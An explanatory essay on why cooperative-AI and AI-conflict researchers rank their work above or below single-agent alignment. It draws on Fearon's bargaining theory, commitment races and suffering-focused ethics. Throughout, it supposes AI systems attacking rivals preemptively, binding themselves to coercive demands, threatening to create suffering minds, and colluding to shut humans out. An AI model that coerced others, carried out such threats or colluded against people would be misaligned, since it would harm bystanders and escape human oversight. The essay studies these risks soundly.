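# Why researchers disagree about the priority of cooperative AI and AI conflict research

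## What the two groups study, and what a ranking depends on

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety disagree about which problem an additional researcher should work on. Most technical safety work concerns single-agent alignment, which means making one AI system try to do what its developer or user wants. A smaller group studies how powerful AI systems will interact when they act for different people, companies or states, including how they will bargain, when they will threaten one another, and why they might fight when a deal would have been better for all of them. Some researchers in this group think bargaining failures between AI systems are among the most important problems anyone can work on now. Many alignment researchers think this work is premature, or worth less than their own.

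The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a British research charity, goes furthest in prioritizing conflict between AI systems, because its staff worry above all about future suffering. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems, and Andrew Critch, who worked on AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley, reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Paul Christiano is a useful representative of the researchers who put alignment first, since he defined the problem with some care and debated the matter with Critch in public.

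### Aligning one system

*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI system as aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. Christiano calls this intent alignment. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he illustrated its absence with the stock example of a system that wants the world to hold a lot of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

The definition leaves out competence. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counts that assistant as aligned, because it has the right aim and a false belief. An aligned system can also overlook a side effect, make a moral error, or build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. The definition doesn't mention other AI systems either, so two perfectly aligned assistants can have conflicting goals if they work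 for two people who want the same house.

Christiano argued for working on alignment in a comment on Critch's (2020) essay *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. AI systems may end up trying to do things that nobody wants, which could be very bad if they are much more competent than people. Developers who can control what their systems are trying to do are more likely to get systems that try to do what they want. Research that gives developers this control therefore lowers the risk.

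### Cooperation between many

Cooperative AI is research on how AI systems, and the people using them, can reach and keep mutually beneficial outcomes. The name comes from a 2020 paper by Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They place alignment largely outside the field, calling it a "vertical" problem, in which a human principal has priority over a machine and researchers try to give the machine the preferences that the human intends. Cooperative AI concerns "horizontal" problems, in which several principals all have preferences that count. Researchers take those preferences as given and ask how all the principals can do better.

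Dafoe and colleagues' main example is traffic. A self-driving car has to understand other road users, such as whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it. It has to communicate, for example to warn the cars behind it of debris. It has to make commitments, because a car in the next lane will make room for it to cross only if it can promise to keep moving and not stay in that lane. And all drivers might gain from better institutions, such as well-designed congestion charges. Dafoe and colleagues find the same four needs in preparing for pandemics, where governments hide outbreaks or break promises to share supplies once a crisis starts.

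Caring about ordinary lives and prosperity is reason enough to want machines that cooperate well, even without any special concern for suffering. COVID-19 killed millions of people and did damage that economists put in the tens of trillions of dollars, and Dafoe and colleagues blame the weak preparation partly on failures of cooperation. They also argue for starting early, because cooperation depends on vocabularies, norms and protocols that are hard to change once people settle on them. A society that deploys many AI systems before thinking about cooperation may lock in a poor arrangement.

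They asked researchers to add cooperation to a list that already included safety, fairness, interpretability and robustness, but did not claim that cooperation matters more than alignment.

### Pareto improvements and two small games

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and no party worse off. Clifton's (2020) research agenda for CLR, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, takes an example from the political scientist Robert Powell. Two countries dispute a territory worth *d* to each. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and war costs each side *c*. Fighting is then worth *pd* − *c* to the first country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* to the second. If both trusted a simulator that gave the same odds, they could use a single draw from it to award the territory instead of fighting. That would be worth *pd* and (1 − *p*)*d*,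 a Pareto improvement in which each country gains *c*. With a territory worth 100, a 60% chance of winning and a war cost of 20, the values rise from 40 and 20 to 60 and 40. War in this example is a costly conflict, an outcome that every party likes less than some other outcome they could have reached.

Why would anyone end up there? Two games from Clifton's agenda show two different obstacles. In each cell the row player's payoff comes first.

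The Prisoner's Dilemma is a common model of an arms race:

| | Column disarms | Column arms |
|---|---|---|
| Row disarms | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Row arms | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Arming yields 0 instead of −1 if the other side disarms, and −2 instead of −3 if the other side arms. Each player therefore arms whatever the other does, and both get −2 instead of the −1 they would get from mutual disarmament. Mutual arming is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. Both players agree that mutual disarmament would be better than mutual arming, but they lack a way to bind themselves to it, so this is a commitment problem.

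In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other:

| | Column swerves | Column drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Row drives on | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Here the best reply depends on the other driver. Against someone who swerves, driving straight gives a payoff of 1 instead of 0. Against someone who drives straight, swerving gives -1 and crashing gives -10. The game has two equilibria in which one driver yields to the other, and a third in which both choose at random. In the random equilibrium, each driver goes straight one time in ten, so they crash once in a hundred meetings. Both drivers prefer every other outcome to a crash, but they disagree about which outcome is best, and this makes it a bargaining problem. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, unless the other driver has done the same.

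These small games leave out most of what makes real disputes hard. Clifton points out that states in a crisis have private information and negotiate over long periods, and that AI systems or their operators may not behave like rational players. The tables are still useful because they separate two problems that need different solutions. Players can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma if they have a trustworthy way to make promises, but in Chicken the ability to make promises can itself cause the crash.

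Dafoe and colleagues thought machine learning researchers had neglected these mixed games, in which interests partly agree and partly clash. The field's famous results came from chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is always the other's loss and cooperation is impossible. They sorted citations by keyword and found that around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. They call the keyword method a rough proxy, and the count predates current AI agents.

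### Different reasons for the same work

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) starts from a moral view. On its *About us* page, it puts reducing involuntary suffering first, whether in people, animals or possible artificial minds, and says that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering. Moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering are called suffering-focused ethics, and an s-risk (suffering risk) is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. CLR's staff hold their view as part of what they describe as a commonsense pluralism about values.

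*AI alignment researchers may have a comparative advantage in reducing s-risks* defines an s-risk as a risk of suffering that is astronomical and also significant compared with all the other suffering one expects in the future. The second condition ensures that s-risks, if anyone can do something about them, are always among the top priorities of people who focus on suffering and care about the far future. Accepting the term does not commit a person to believing that any particular s-risk is likely.

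In *CLR's work on multi-agent systems*, researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) count agents that deliberately cause great suffering among the largest s-risks in expectation. They think that designing powerful AI systems to be more cooperative is one of the most promising ways to reduce these risks, and that such systems would be valuable to everybody interested in the long-run future.

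The Cooperative AI Foundation makes no such moral claim. GovAI, the Oxford centre where Dafoe worked, says in its summary *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that the founders set up the foundation in response to the 2020 paper. Its stated mission is to improve the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI for the benefit of all. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the foundation by Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), sorts failures between AI agents into three kinds. Miscoordination is failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, conflict is failure to cooperate among agents with different goals, and collusion is cooperation that people do not want, as between competing sellers in a market. Hammond and colleagues think researchers have neglected these risks partly because advanced multi-agent systems have been rare, and partly because nobody has yet solved the simpler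 problem of making one advanced system safe.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) focuses on human extinction because extinction is relatively concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad. It sorts 29 research directions by the number of human stakeholders and AI systems involved, from single/single (one person, one system) to multi/multi (several of each). In his essay later that year, Critch argued that progress on the single/single case is not enough for humanity's survival.

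### Few people hold either ranking in its pure form

The labels fit even Critch's own rankings badly. In the same essay, he gave ten existing research areas scores, which he called entirely subjective, for how much they help avert extinction-level risks from AI. Preference learning, in which a system learns what its user wants, got 1 out of 10. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents to interact, got 2. He expected it would mostly help companies deploy fleets of fast-moving machines, and he feared that even its cooperative branch could make it easier for machines to collude and shut humans out. He gave his top score, 8, to accountability in machine learning and to interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. He classed interpretability as single/single work.

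In the discussion beneath the essay, Christiano denied taking a strong stand for putting all hopes on alignment. He said that improving AI at the tasks most useful for guiding society was among the most important research outside alignment. He suspected that he and Critch disagreed over quantitative estimates of various risks.

The two communities also share people. Hammond and colleagues include Clifton, who works at CLR, and researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the safety organisations Apollo Research and FAR.AI, though they caution that authorship does not mean endorsement of every claim. An early web page of the Cooperative AI Foundation named Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as a prospective trustee. CLR now studies "model personas", the personality traits that a single model picks up in training, alongside its work on bargaining (Center on Long-Term Risk, *Summer Update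 2026*, 2026). So "mainstream", the usual label for alignment research in this dispute, loosely covers people who agree on little more than studying one system at a time.

### The product behind a ranking

Anyone who ranks two problems compares two products, whether or not they write them down. For each problem:

harm averted = how likely the problem is × how bad it would be × how likely it is to stay unsolved without the work × the share of it that the work would remove

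The Cooperative AI Foundation chooses research by similar criteria: importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance combines how likely a problem is with how bad it would be. Neglectedness bears on whether others will solve the problem anyway, and tractability bears on how much of it the extra work would remove.

The numbers in the next table are invented and are meant only to illustrate how easily the ranking changes. A badness of 1 means a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.

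| Case | Likely | Bad | Stays unsolved | Share removed | Product × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 0.20 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| AI conflict | 0.02 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| AI conflict, if its suffering makes it ten times as bad | 0.02 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.03 | 4.8 |
| Misalignment, if developers will mostly fix it anyway | 0.20 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| AI conflict, ten times as bad, if later AI systems will mostly solve it | 0.02 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.3 |

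Someone who accepts the first two rows works on alignment. A suffering-focused person could agree with them on every fact but count conflict as ten times as bad, which puts conflict research ahead by almost five to one. A person with no special view about suffering can also favor conflict research if they expect companies to align their systems for commercial reasons. The suffering-focused person goes back to alignment if they become convinced that capable AI systems will work out bargaining for themselves.

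The Center on Long-Term Risk's own *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* gives reasons both for and against prioritising them. It says the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, which counts against working on them for anyone who expects a good future. But it also argues that they are very neglected and that avoiding them may be easier than fully solving alignment, though it concedes that the comparison of tractability is unclear.

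Two things complicate this product. The problems affect each other, since success or failure at alignment changes which systems meet and what goals they have. The work can also make a problem worse, in which case the share it removes is negative. Critch's fear of collusion is one example, and Dafoe and colleagues warn that cooperative skills can be used to exclude outsiders and are close to the skills of coercion.

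The sections that follow test these factors, beginning with how conflict between capable AI systems could arise at all.

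## How conflict between capable AI systems could arise

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared. Parties who understand this ought to find terms that leave both better off than fighting, so a sceptic can doubt that very capable AI systems would ever fight instead. Political scientists studied the same puzzle about states long before anyone applied it to AI, and their standard answer comes from James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) builds on that answer for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human capabilities.

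Fearon sets aside wars caused by leaders who reason badly, or who gain from war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Both problems could arise with AI, since a system may bargain badly and the company or state that deploys it may not suffer the harm of a fight. But if parties can end up fighting even when they reason well and suffer the harm themselves, then AI conflict is a concern even without these problems.

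### Some deal beats fighting

Two parties, A and B, have to divide a stake of 100, but either can start a war instead. The winner takes everything, and the war costs each side 20. At even odds, each side expects 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 from fighting, so both do better with any split that gives A between 30 and 70. Fearon, who uses these numbers, calls this span the bargaining range. It is 40 wide because the war would cost the two sides 40 in total.

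Unequal strength shifts the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, but doesn't eliminate it. If A would win 70% of the time, A expects 50 from war and B expects 10, so A's share can be anywhere from 50 to 90. In general, if A's chance of winning is *p*, the range runs from 100*p* − 20 to 100*p* + 20. A stronger party can therefore ask for more, but its strength gives it no reason to fight. This undercuts the popular explanation that states go to war when they expect the benefits to exceed the costs. Even if A expects to gain 50 from war, it would do better with a settlement that gives it 60.

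The result assumes that there is a true probability that A would win, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the parties can divide the stake as finely as they like. Fearon thinks these assumptions are undemanding. A throne is an obvious exception to the third, since only one prince can occupy it. But parties can usually compensate each other, take turns, or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done with construction contracts. Fearon suspects that when a prize seems indivisible, the cause is usually domestic politics.

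So something has to stop A and B from settling anywhere between 30 and 70.

### Not knowing how strong the other side is

Suppose B knows its own strength but A does not. There is a 60% chance that B is weak, in which case A would win a fight 70% of the time, and a 40% chance that B is strong, in which case A would win only 30% of the time. A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

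A weak B expects 10 from war, so it accepts any demand up to 90 of the 100 at stake. A strong B expects 50, so it rejects any demand above 50. A can demand 50, which B always accepts, or 90, which only a weak B accepts. A strong B would fight, leaving A with an expected 30 from the war minus a cost of 20, or 10. A thinks B is 60% likely to be weak, so demanding 90 earns it 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 10 = 58 on average. That is more than 50, so a rational A takes a 40% risk of war. It would do the same whenever it thought B more likely to be weak than strong.

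If A knew B's strength, it would demand 90 from a weak B and 50 from a strong one, and earn 74 on average instead of 58. The difference of 16 is the expected loss from war, a 40% chance of losing 40. Asking B would not help, because a weak B that passes for strong gets 50 instead of 10, so every B would claim to be strong. Fearon proves more generally that if announcements have no direct effect on payoffs, then in any equilibrium where A does not pick its demand at random, A demands the same thing whatever B announces, and the risk of war stays the same.

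A learns something from an announcement only if a weak B would be unwilling to make it. In this example, a weak B gains 40 by passing as strong, so a signal is convincing only if sending it would lose a weak B more than 40. Fearon points out that such signals are often actions that create a real risk of war, such as mobilizing troops.

He gives two historical cases. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. German leaders expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg" and discounted the warning. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims alone, and revealing the plan of attack would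 have ruined it. With the costs used here, beliefs like these leave no bargaining range, because a side that expects an even fight wants at least 30 and a side that puts its chances at, say, 95% wants at least 75.

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that information failures are especially likely between AI and people, because people find AI capabilities hard to measure and AI systems hard to interpret. Two AI systems might have the same trouble with each other, but they might also have much better tools than people have for inspecting a rival.

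If B can prove its strength, the outcome depends on whether it wants to. Clifton's essay in the 2022 series, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, applies an economic argument called unraveling. If a strong B can prove its strength and would get slightly more than 50 by doing so, it will. A then concludes that any B that stays silent is weak and demands 90 from it, which the weak B gives up. A and B avoid war even though no rule requires B to disclose its strength.

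Unraveling fails when B would have to reveal too much to prove its strength, such as a secret technology that A could copy or defeat. Clifton suggests that AGIs could avoid this problem by making copies of themselves, letting the copies inspect each other, and having them report back only what the two sides need for a bargain. He also cites a result from his work with DiGiovanni that some equilibrium without waste always exists if agents can disclose information on the condition that the other side commits to an agreement. In that case, a lasting failure to disclose has to come from practical obstacles rather than incentives.

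### Promises that will not hold

Conflict can arise even without uncertainty. Suppose both sides know the odds are even, but B is growing and will soon be able to dictate terms. The stake of 100 is now an income of 20 a year for five years, and from the second year B could take all of it. If A fights now, it expects 30. If A waits, it can count on at most this year's income of 20, so it fights.

B would promise A 8 a year for all five years. That would give A 40 and leave B with 60, twice what B expects from war. Both prefer this deal to fighting, but A knows that nothing would make B keep the promise next year.

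Fearon models a dispute with no fixed end and finds that preventive attack becomes rational once a party's expected decline is large enough compared with its costs of fighting. The declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it fears being attacked. Neither side has misread the other, and neither has to be greedy or hostile. The rising side can sometimes prevent war by giving away part of its new strength or limiting its growth, which is how Fearon interprets the old diplomatic practice of "compensation" between great powers. In the example, B could keep the peace by paying A a little more than 10 on top of A's first-year income.

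Commitment problems are the cause of conflict that carries over most easily to AI, where one party may improve much faster than another. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to governments, and argues that commitment problems in particular add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war over advanced AI. An AI system that expected a rival to overtake it would face the same choice about whether to attack first, if it had comparable power to act and nobody could enforce a deal.

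A first-strike advantage can also prevent a peaceful deal, even if neither side's strength is changing. Suppose that whoever attacks first wins 75% of the time. Attacking first is then worth 55 to each side, and no division of 100 gives both of them 55. They would still prefer an even split to a war in which both attack at the same time, but neither can trust the other to keep to it. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would prefer peace to a gunfight. Repeated dealings don't help, because the loser can't retaliate later. Fearon doubts that advantages this large explain many wars. A smaller advantage, with the attacker winning 60% of the time, only narrows the range of acceptable deals from 30–70 to 40–60, which makes every other obstacle to a deal harder to overcome.

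Indivisible prizes can also create commitment problems. If A and B toss a coin for a holy site worth 100, each expects 50, which is better than war. But the loser gets nothing and can still expect 30 from fighting, so the toss prevents war only if both sides can commit beforehand to accept the result. Powell (2006) argues on similar grounds that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem rather than a separate explanation of war.

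### Committing too soon

AGIs may be much better than states at keeping promises. Clifton mentions a "value handshake", in which two systems jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. A system could also let its counterpart inspect a copy of it to check which commitments it has made. In the last example, B could use tools like these to reassure A, and A would not attack.

The same tools let a party bind itself to a demand. In *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) considers "consequentialists", a term he uses more narrowly than philosophers do, for agents that choose purely by the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how their situation came about. Such an agent threatens anyone it expects to give in, and it gives in to credible threats itself unless its reputation matters enough to stop it. Against an opponent like that,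 whoever commits first gets most of what it wants, so each has a reason to commit before it learns what the other has done. Who counts as first depends on how much each agent had learned about the other when it chose, and has little to do with clock time.

In the running example, each side can either lock in a demand of 60 and fight if it doesn't get it, or stay flexible. Two flexible parties settle on 50 each, and a flexible party accepts a locked-in party's demand. Fighting is still worth 30. A's payoff is listed first.

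| | B stays flexible | B locks in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| A locks in 60 | 60, 40 | 30, 30 |

This is the game of Chicken again. If A thinks B will lock in with probability *q*, then locking in is worth 60 − 30*q* to A and staying flexible is worth 50 − 10*q*, so A does better by locking in whenever *q* is below one half. If each side thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will lock in, each expects 48 from locking in and 46 from staying flexible, so both lock in and they go to war. Each side knows the other's military strength perfectly and can bind itself perfectly, and this war would not happen if neither could commit.

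The Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 research agenda describes how two AI systems could come into conflict. Each can lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of some resource, but the other needs time to verify this. During that delay, both can lock in their demands, which together exceed the whole resource.

Good intentions would not rule out conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. The two solutions often agree, but not always. Suppose A and B have 100 to divide, get nothing without a deal, and B has no use for more than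 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives A about 67 and B about 33, because A could have gained twice as much. If A has committed to Kalai–Smorodinsky and B to Nash, the demands they consider fair add up to 117. In Kokotajlo's story, the two AGIs end up in all-out war.

One objection is that no intelligent system would make such a stupid commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to go first pushes agents to decide while they still know little, so they may be less wise then than they will be later, or than people are now. Another objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that people cannot bind themselves by rewriting their own code, and that some AGIs may be harder to retaliate against and less restrained by reputation. People also do fight, especially where no higher authority governs them.

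He introduced these claims as strong, vague and "weakly held", and ended by saying he wasn't certain the problem was a big one. He also wrote that he would not be surprised if solving bargaining turned out to be more important than giving AI the right values. In a note added in September 2020, he called commitment races one of the most important things to think about.

The Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken suggest that being better able to make commitments can prevent some wars and cause others. Clifton warns that even a partial improvement can backfire, because actors may make more threats when their threats are more credible. He reports that some of CLR's internal modelling supports this. Research that only makes AI systems better at committing could therefore do harm.

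Conditional commitments are a promising way to avoid conflict. Clifton suggests a hierarchy in which parties agree that if their first commitments clash, they will try a second bargaining procedure, and then a third, before fighting. Safe Pareto improvements are a special case of this kind of failsafe. They change how parties bargain so that all of them do better, whatever their original strategies were.

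### The classification of 2022

The 2022 series tries to list every way that costly conflict can arise between agents that maximize expected utility, leaving out a few edge cases that its authors find implausible. Clifton argues informally that the list is complete. Start with parties who have no secrets. A theorem in game theory says that if they can make conditional commitments and randomize together, then any efficient outcome that gives each party more than it could guarantee itself is available in equilibrium. If every equilibrium is wasteful, they must lack one of those abilities, or else they have secrets after all. If a good equilibrium does exist, they may settle into a bad one, or they may fail to reach any equilibrium because they have guessed wrong about each other's strategies. That gives six causes:

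| Cause | What it looks like | Would perfect commitment and disclosure remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Private information that a party can't or won't disclose | A demands 90 and meets a strong B | Yes |
| Inability to commit to peace | A attacks before B outgrows it | Yes |
| An indivisible stake and no way to randomize | Neither side trusts any coin toss for the holy site | Only with a usable lottery |
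| A bad equilibrium although a good one exists | Each side arms only because it expects the other to | Not necessarily |
| Miscoordination | Both sides lock in 60 | No |
| Fear of parties who punish cooperation | A refuses all deals because it thinks B attacks anyone willing to make one | No |

Clifton thinks the fourth cause is unlikely and the sixth implausible. Fearon also thought that a small number of states would easily resolve the fourth by communicating. The essay seems inconsistent about the third, indivisibility. Its appendix lists indivisibility as a cause of costly conflict, but according to a footnote, rational agents who fight over an indivisible prize are not being inefficient, presumably because no outcome they can reach would be better for both.

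The main remaining causes of conflict are private information, inability to commit and miscoordination. CLR added miscoordination to Fearon's framework, which assumes that rational states will coordinate on a good equilibrium if there is one. Clifton assumes only that each agent does what looks best given its own beliefs, and an agent's beliefs about another's commitments can be reasonable but wrong. Without this small change in assumptions, commitment races would hardly appear in the list of causes.

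All parties would rather have avoided the conflicts in the table, but some agents might not want to avoid conflict. Clifton describes pure spite, where an agent acts as though it aims to make another agent worse off, and unforgivingness, where an agent would rather punish its opponent forever than accept less than it asked for. He considers these extreme forms quite unlikely. Milder versions matter more because they shrink the bargaining range, which worsens all the other causes of conflict.

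In the running example, suppose each side feels half a point of loss for every point the other ends up with. At even odds, each side now needs about 43 to prefer peace, so the range of deals both would accept narrows from 30–70 to about 43–57. If each side minds the other's gains as much as it values its own, only an exact 50–50 split remains acceptable to both. If each minds the other's gains even more, there is no deal that both prefer to war, and by their own standards conflict no longer leaves them worse off overall.

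Clifton suspects that training could give AI systems preferences like these if it selects the systems that score best against their opponents. Evolutionary game theorists have shown that spite can spread when success depends on outdoing rivals, since harming a rival is then as good as helping oneself. Clifton also thinks a system could pick up conflict-prone preferences by misreading people. Negotiators often wrongly assume that whatever helps the other side hurts their own, and a system that learned from their behavior might mistake this error for spite.

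The classification defines conflict by inefficiency, which, as Clifton admits, does not single out the particularly bad conflicts. It counts a trade negotiation that ends slightly worse than it might have as the same kind of failure as a war that ruins both sides. The classification can show that harmful conflict between rational agents is possible and how it would happen, but not how often it would happen or how bad it would be. This limits its use for ranking research problems.

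### Would very capable agents always find a deal?

Many people first assume that systems far cleverer than people would foresee the waste of conflict and avoid it. Allan Dafoe, the first author of the 2020 paper that named cooperative AI, has called this the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". In its simplest version, agents rely on the abilities already described. Because they can inspect copies of each other and build successors bound to a treaty, they have little to fear from secrets or broken promises.

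That version does not address commitment races. The best argument that capable agents would avoid those too comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and is based on what he calls logical decision theory. An agent that follows such a theory chooses the way of responding that would serve it best, given that others can predict how it responds, rather than treating its opponent's commitment as a fixed fact to which it must adapt. Yudkowsky thinks that only agents who respond foolishly to a committed opponent get caught in commitment races.

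He illustrates this with a game in which one player demands a share of 10 and the other either accepts or refuses, which leaves both with nothing. Someone who thinks 5 is fair and faces a demand for 6 should accept with a probability slightly below five-sixths. The greedy player then gets slightly less than 5 on average, so demanding 6 is worse than asking for 5, even for a player who commits to the demand first.

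The same method applies to A and B. Suppose A demands 60, B considers 50 fair, and war is worth 30 to each. If B accepts with a probability just under two-thirds, A expects just under 60 × 2/3 + 30 × 1/3 = 50, so it gains nothing by demanding 60 instead of 50. When someone makes the demand, B expects about 37, less than the 40 it would get by giving in, and there is a one-in-three chance of war. The hope is that few will make such demands. B can also refuse less often when war is worse. If each side lost 1,050 in a war, B would need to refuse a demand of 60 only about once in a hundred times to make it unprofitable.

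Yudkowsky's method also makes war less likely when the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair. If A sincerely believes that 55 is its fair share, B accepts nearly 80% of the time, whereas war would be certain if both sides held rigidly to their own standards. Clifton cites the method as an example of the bargaining research he wants done, and notes that agents who used it could behave wastefully and still avoid catastrophe.

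But the policy deters only opponents who take it into account before they commit. Suppose A locked in its demand of 60 without considering how B would respond, or because it expected most opponents to give in. B's refusals then lead to war a third of the time without deterring anyone. A can also reason as B does, decide that yielding to firm opponents would invite exploitation, and hold to its own demand on principle. Both are then following policies that make sense against opponents who adapt, even though neither of them does.

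Kokotajlo replied to Yudkowsky that agents worthy of being called rational will probably handle such cases gracefully, but that he was not confident the AGIs people build will be rational in that sense. The standard theory of rationality that experts would offer today tells an agent to make the best reply to whatever the other side has committed to. An early AGI might pick up this way of reasoning from its designers or its training, and could be caught in a race before it learned anything better. Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, a close relative of Yudkowsky's approach, is less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. He says he has worked on the problem off and on since 2009 without much progress.

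The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argues that agents have no need to rush their commitments when they never meet and bargain by simulating each other, a setting that Kokotajlo considered especially dangerous. An agent has to commit only before it looks at the other's commitment, so it can refuse to look and think for as long as it likes first. According to the post, it should then choose a moderate demand, with punishments that grow in proportion to how much the two demands conflict. In the post's example, both sides demand 51% of a pie. Each destroys part of the other's share, leaving both with 47%, a modest loss compared with mutual destruction.

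Its author then began to doubt the solution, and by 13 April 2025 put the chance that it worked at 75%. Three days later, the author noted a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent could add an exception under which it yields to any opponent that locked itself in without knowing about the exception. Adding the exception seems harmless, because it cannot have encouraged an opponent that didn't know about it. But if agents do add it, locking in blindly can be advantageous after all, and the race may start again. This left the narrower claim that proportionate punishments can keep a small clash from growing into a disaster.

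Clifton's replies to the optimists are more practical. His strongest reply concerns timing. Early on, when several actors are developing powerful AI at once, a system that stops to build a more transparent successor may fall behind its rivals, and falling behind may be worse than staying opaque. Systems may also gain the power to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect a rival or design a trustworthy successor. Until then, they might be little better than people at solving informational and commitment problems. Both possibilities depend on the order in which capabilities arrive, which nobody knows yet, and both matter less as systems mature.

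His remaining reply would apply to mature systems too. A complex civilization's willingness to fight may depend on so many things that no summary captures it, and an opponent could learn it only by running computationally demanding simulations of what the civilization would do in many situations. The opponent might also be unable to check that what it had received was genuine. This argument is conjecture about the far future, and it assumes that verification will remain hard for agents whose other abilities have grown enormously.

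The objection is therefore strongest against private information and broken promises between mature systems, and weakest against hasty commitments by early ones. Even Kokotajlo has said that if AGIs come to run the world and are no better than people at handling these problems, by far the most likely outcome is that they talk, squabble, perhaps fight here and there, and end up with norms and a stable government. He works on the problem because he considers the remaining risk unacceptably high.

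## Why suffering-focused researchers rank conflict first

A small remaining risk of conflict can justify a lot of work if the conflict could be far worse than anything else that might go wrong. CLR's researchers think it could be, because powerful AI systems that threaten each other might cause suffering on purpose.

### From a threat to an s-risk

In the preface to its 2020 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk names three ways an s-risk could come about: malevolence, accident and conflict. A sadistic dictator with advanced technology would be a case of malevolence. In an accident, suffering is a side effect of pursuing another goal, as in an economy that runs on digital minds that happen to be miserable. In a conflict, agents cause suffering while struggling over something else. CLR's staff consider conflict among the most important, tractable and neglected of these. They worry most about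 strategic threats against altruistic values, which may be among the largest sources of expected suffering.

A threatener tries to win a concession by promising to do something the other side hates if it refuses, and picks the harm to fit the target. A threat against an AI system that wants only paperclips would target its paperclips. But if a system cares about suffering, or works for people who do, someone can threaten to cause suffering, even if the threatener is indifferent to it.

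Suppose, with invented numbers, that A demands 30 units of resources from B, which wants above all to prevent suffering. If B refuses, A threatens to create a population of miserable minds, which B would consider as bad as losing *H* units. If B thinks there is a probability *q* that A will follow through, its expected loss is *q* × *H* from refusing and 30 from giving in. A threat slightly worse than 30 is therefore enough if B is certain that A will follow through, but A needs a threat worse than 300 if B thinks the chance is only one in ten. So when extra harm is easy to produce, a threatener who isn't fully believed has a reason to threaten more of it.

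If B gives in, A gets its 30 and nobody suffers. The s-risk arises when B refuses and A carries out its threat. By then, doing the harm takes effort and gains A nothing, so A will usually go through with it only if it bound itself beforehand or wants others to believe its next threat. B might refuse because it thinks A is bluffing, or because it has bound itself never to give in. These failures of information and commitment can lead even careful reasoners into war.

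CLR cites the Cold War as a precedent and warns in the preface that threats may do significantly more damage once transformative AI exists, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The Cold War is a mixed precedent, though, because the superpowers threatened each other with annihilation for four decades and neither carried out the threat.

In ordinary extinction scenarios, by contrast, the harm is a by-product. An AI system seeking land and energy for some unrelated purpose might kill everyone because people are in the way. The harm stops when everybody is dead, and it would take the same form whatever the victims cared about. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who ran the Alignment Newsletter, made a similar point in a comment on the Center on Long-Term Risk's preface. He thought it would be quite surprising if an amoral AI found it useful for people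 to suffer rather than not exist, and he saw little reason to expect an immoral AI. That left conflict and executed threats as the most plausible route to the worst outcomes.

Shah accepted the argument but still ranked the work lower. He thought the agenda made sense for people who believe that s-risks far outweigh extinction. For everyone else, he expected other technical safety research to do more good, because an AI that simply doesn't care about people seemed to him more likely and easier to address technically.

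An agent can also threaten extinction, as states come close to doing with nuclear deterrence. But the number of deaths is limited to the number of people alive, while an agent can keep creating minds that suffer for as long as it has computers to run them. Someone who counts the future generations that extinction would prevent can reply that the loss is astronomical too. That disagreement is about ethics, and game theory can't resolve it.

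### How much worse the outcome has to be

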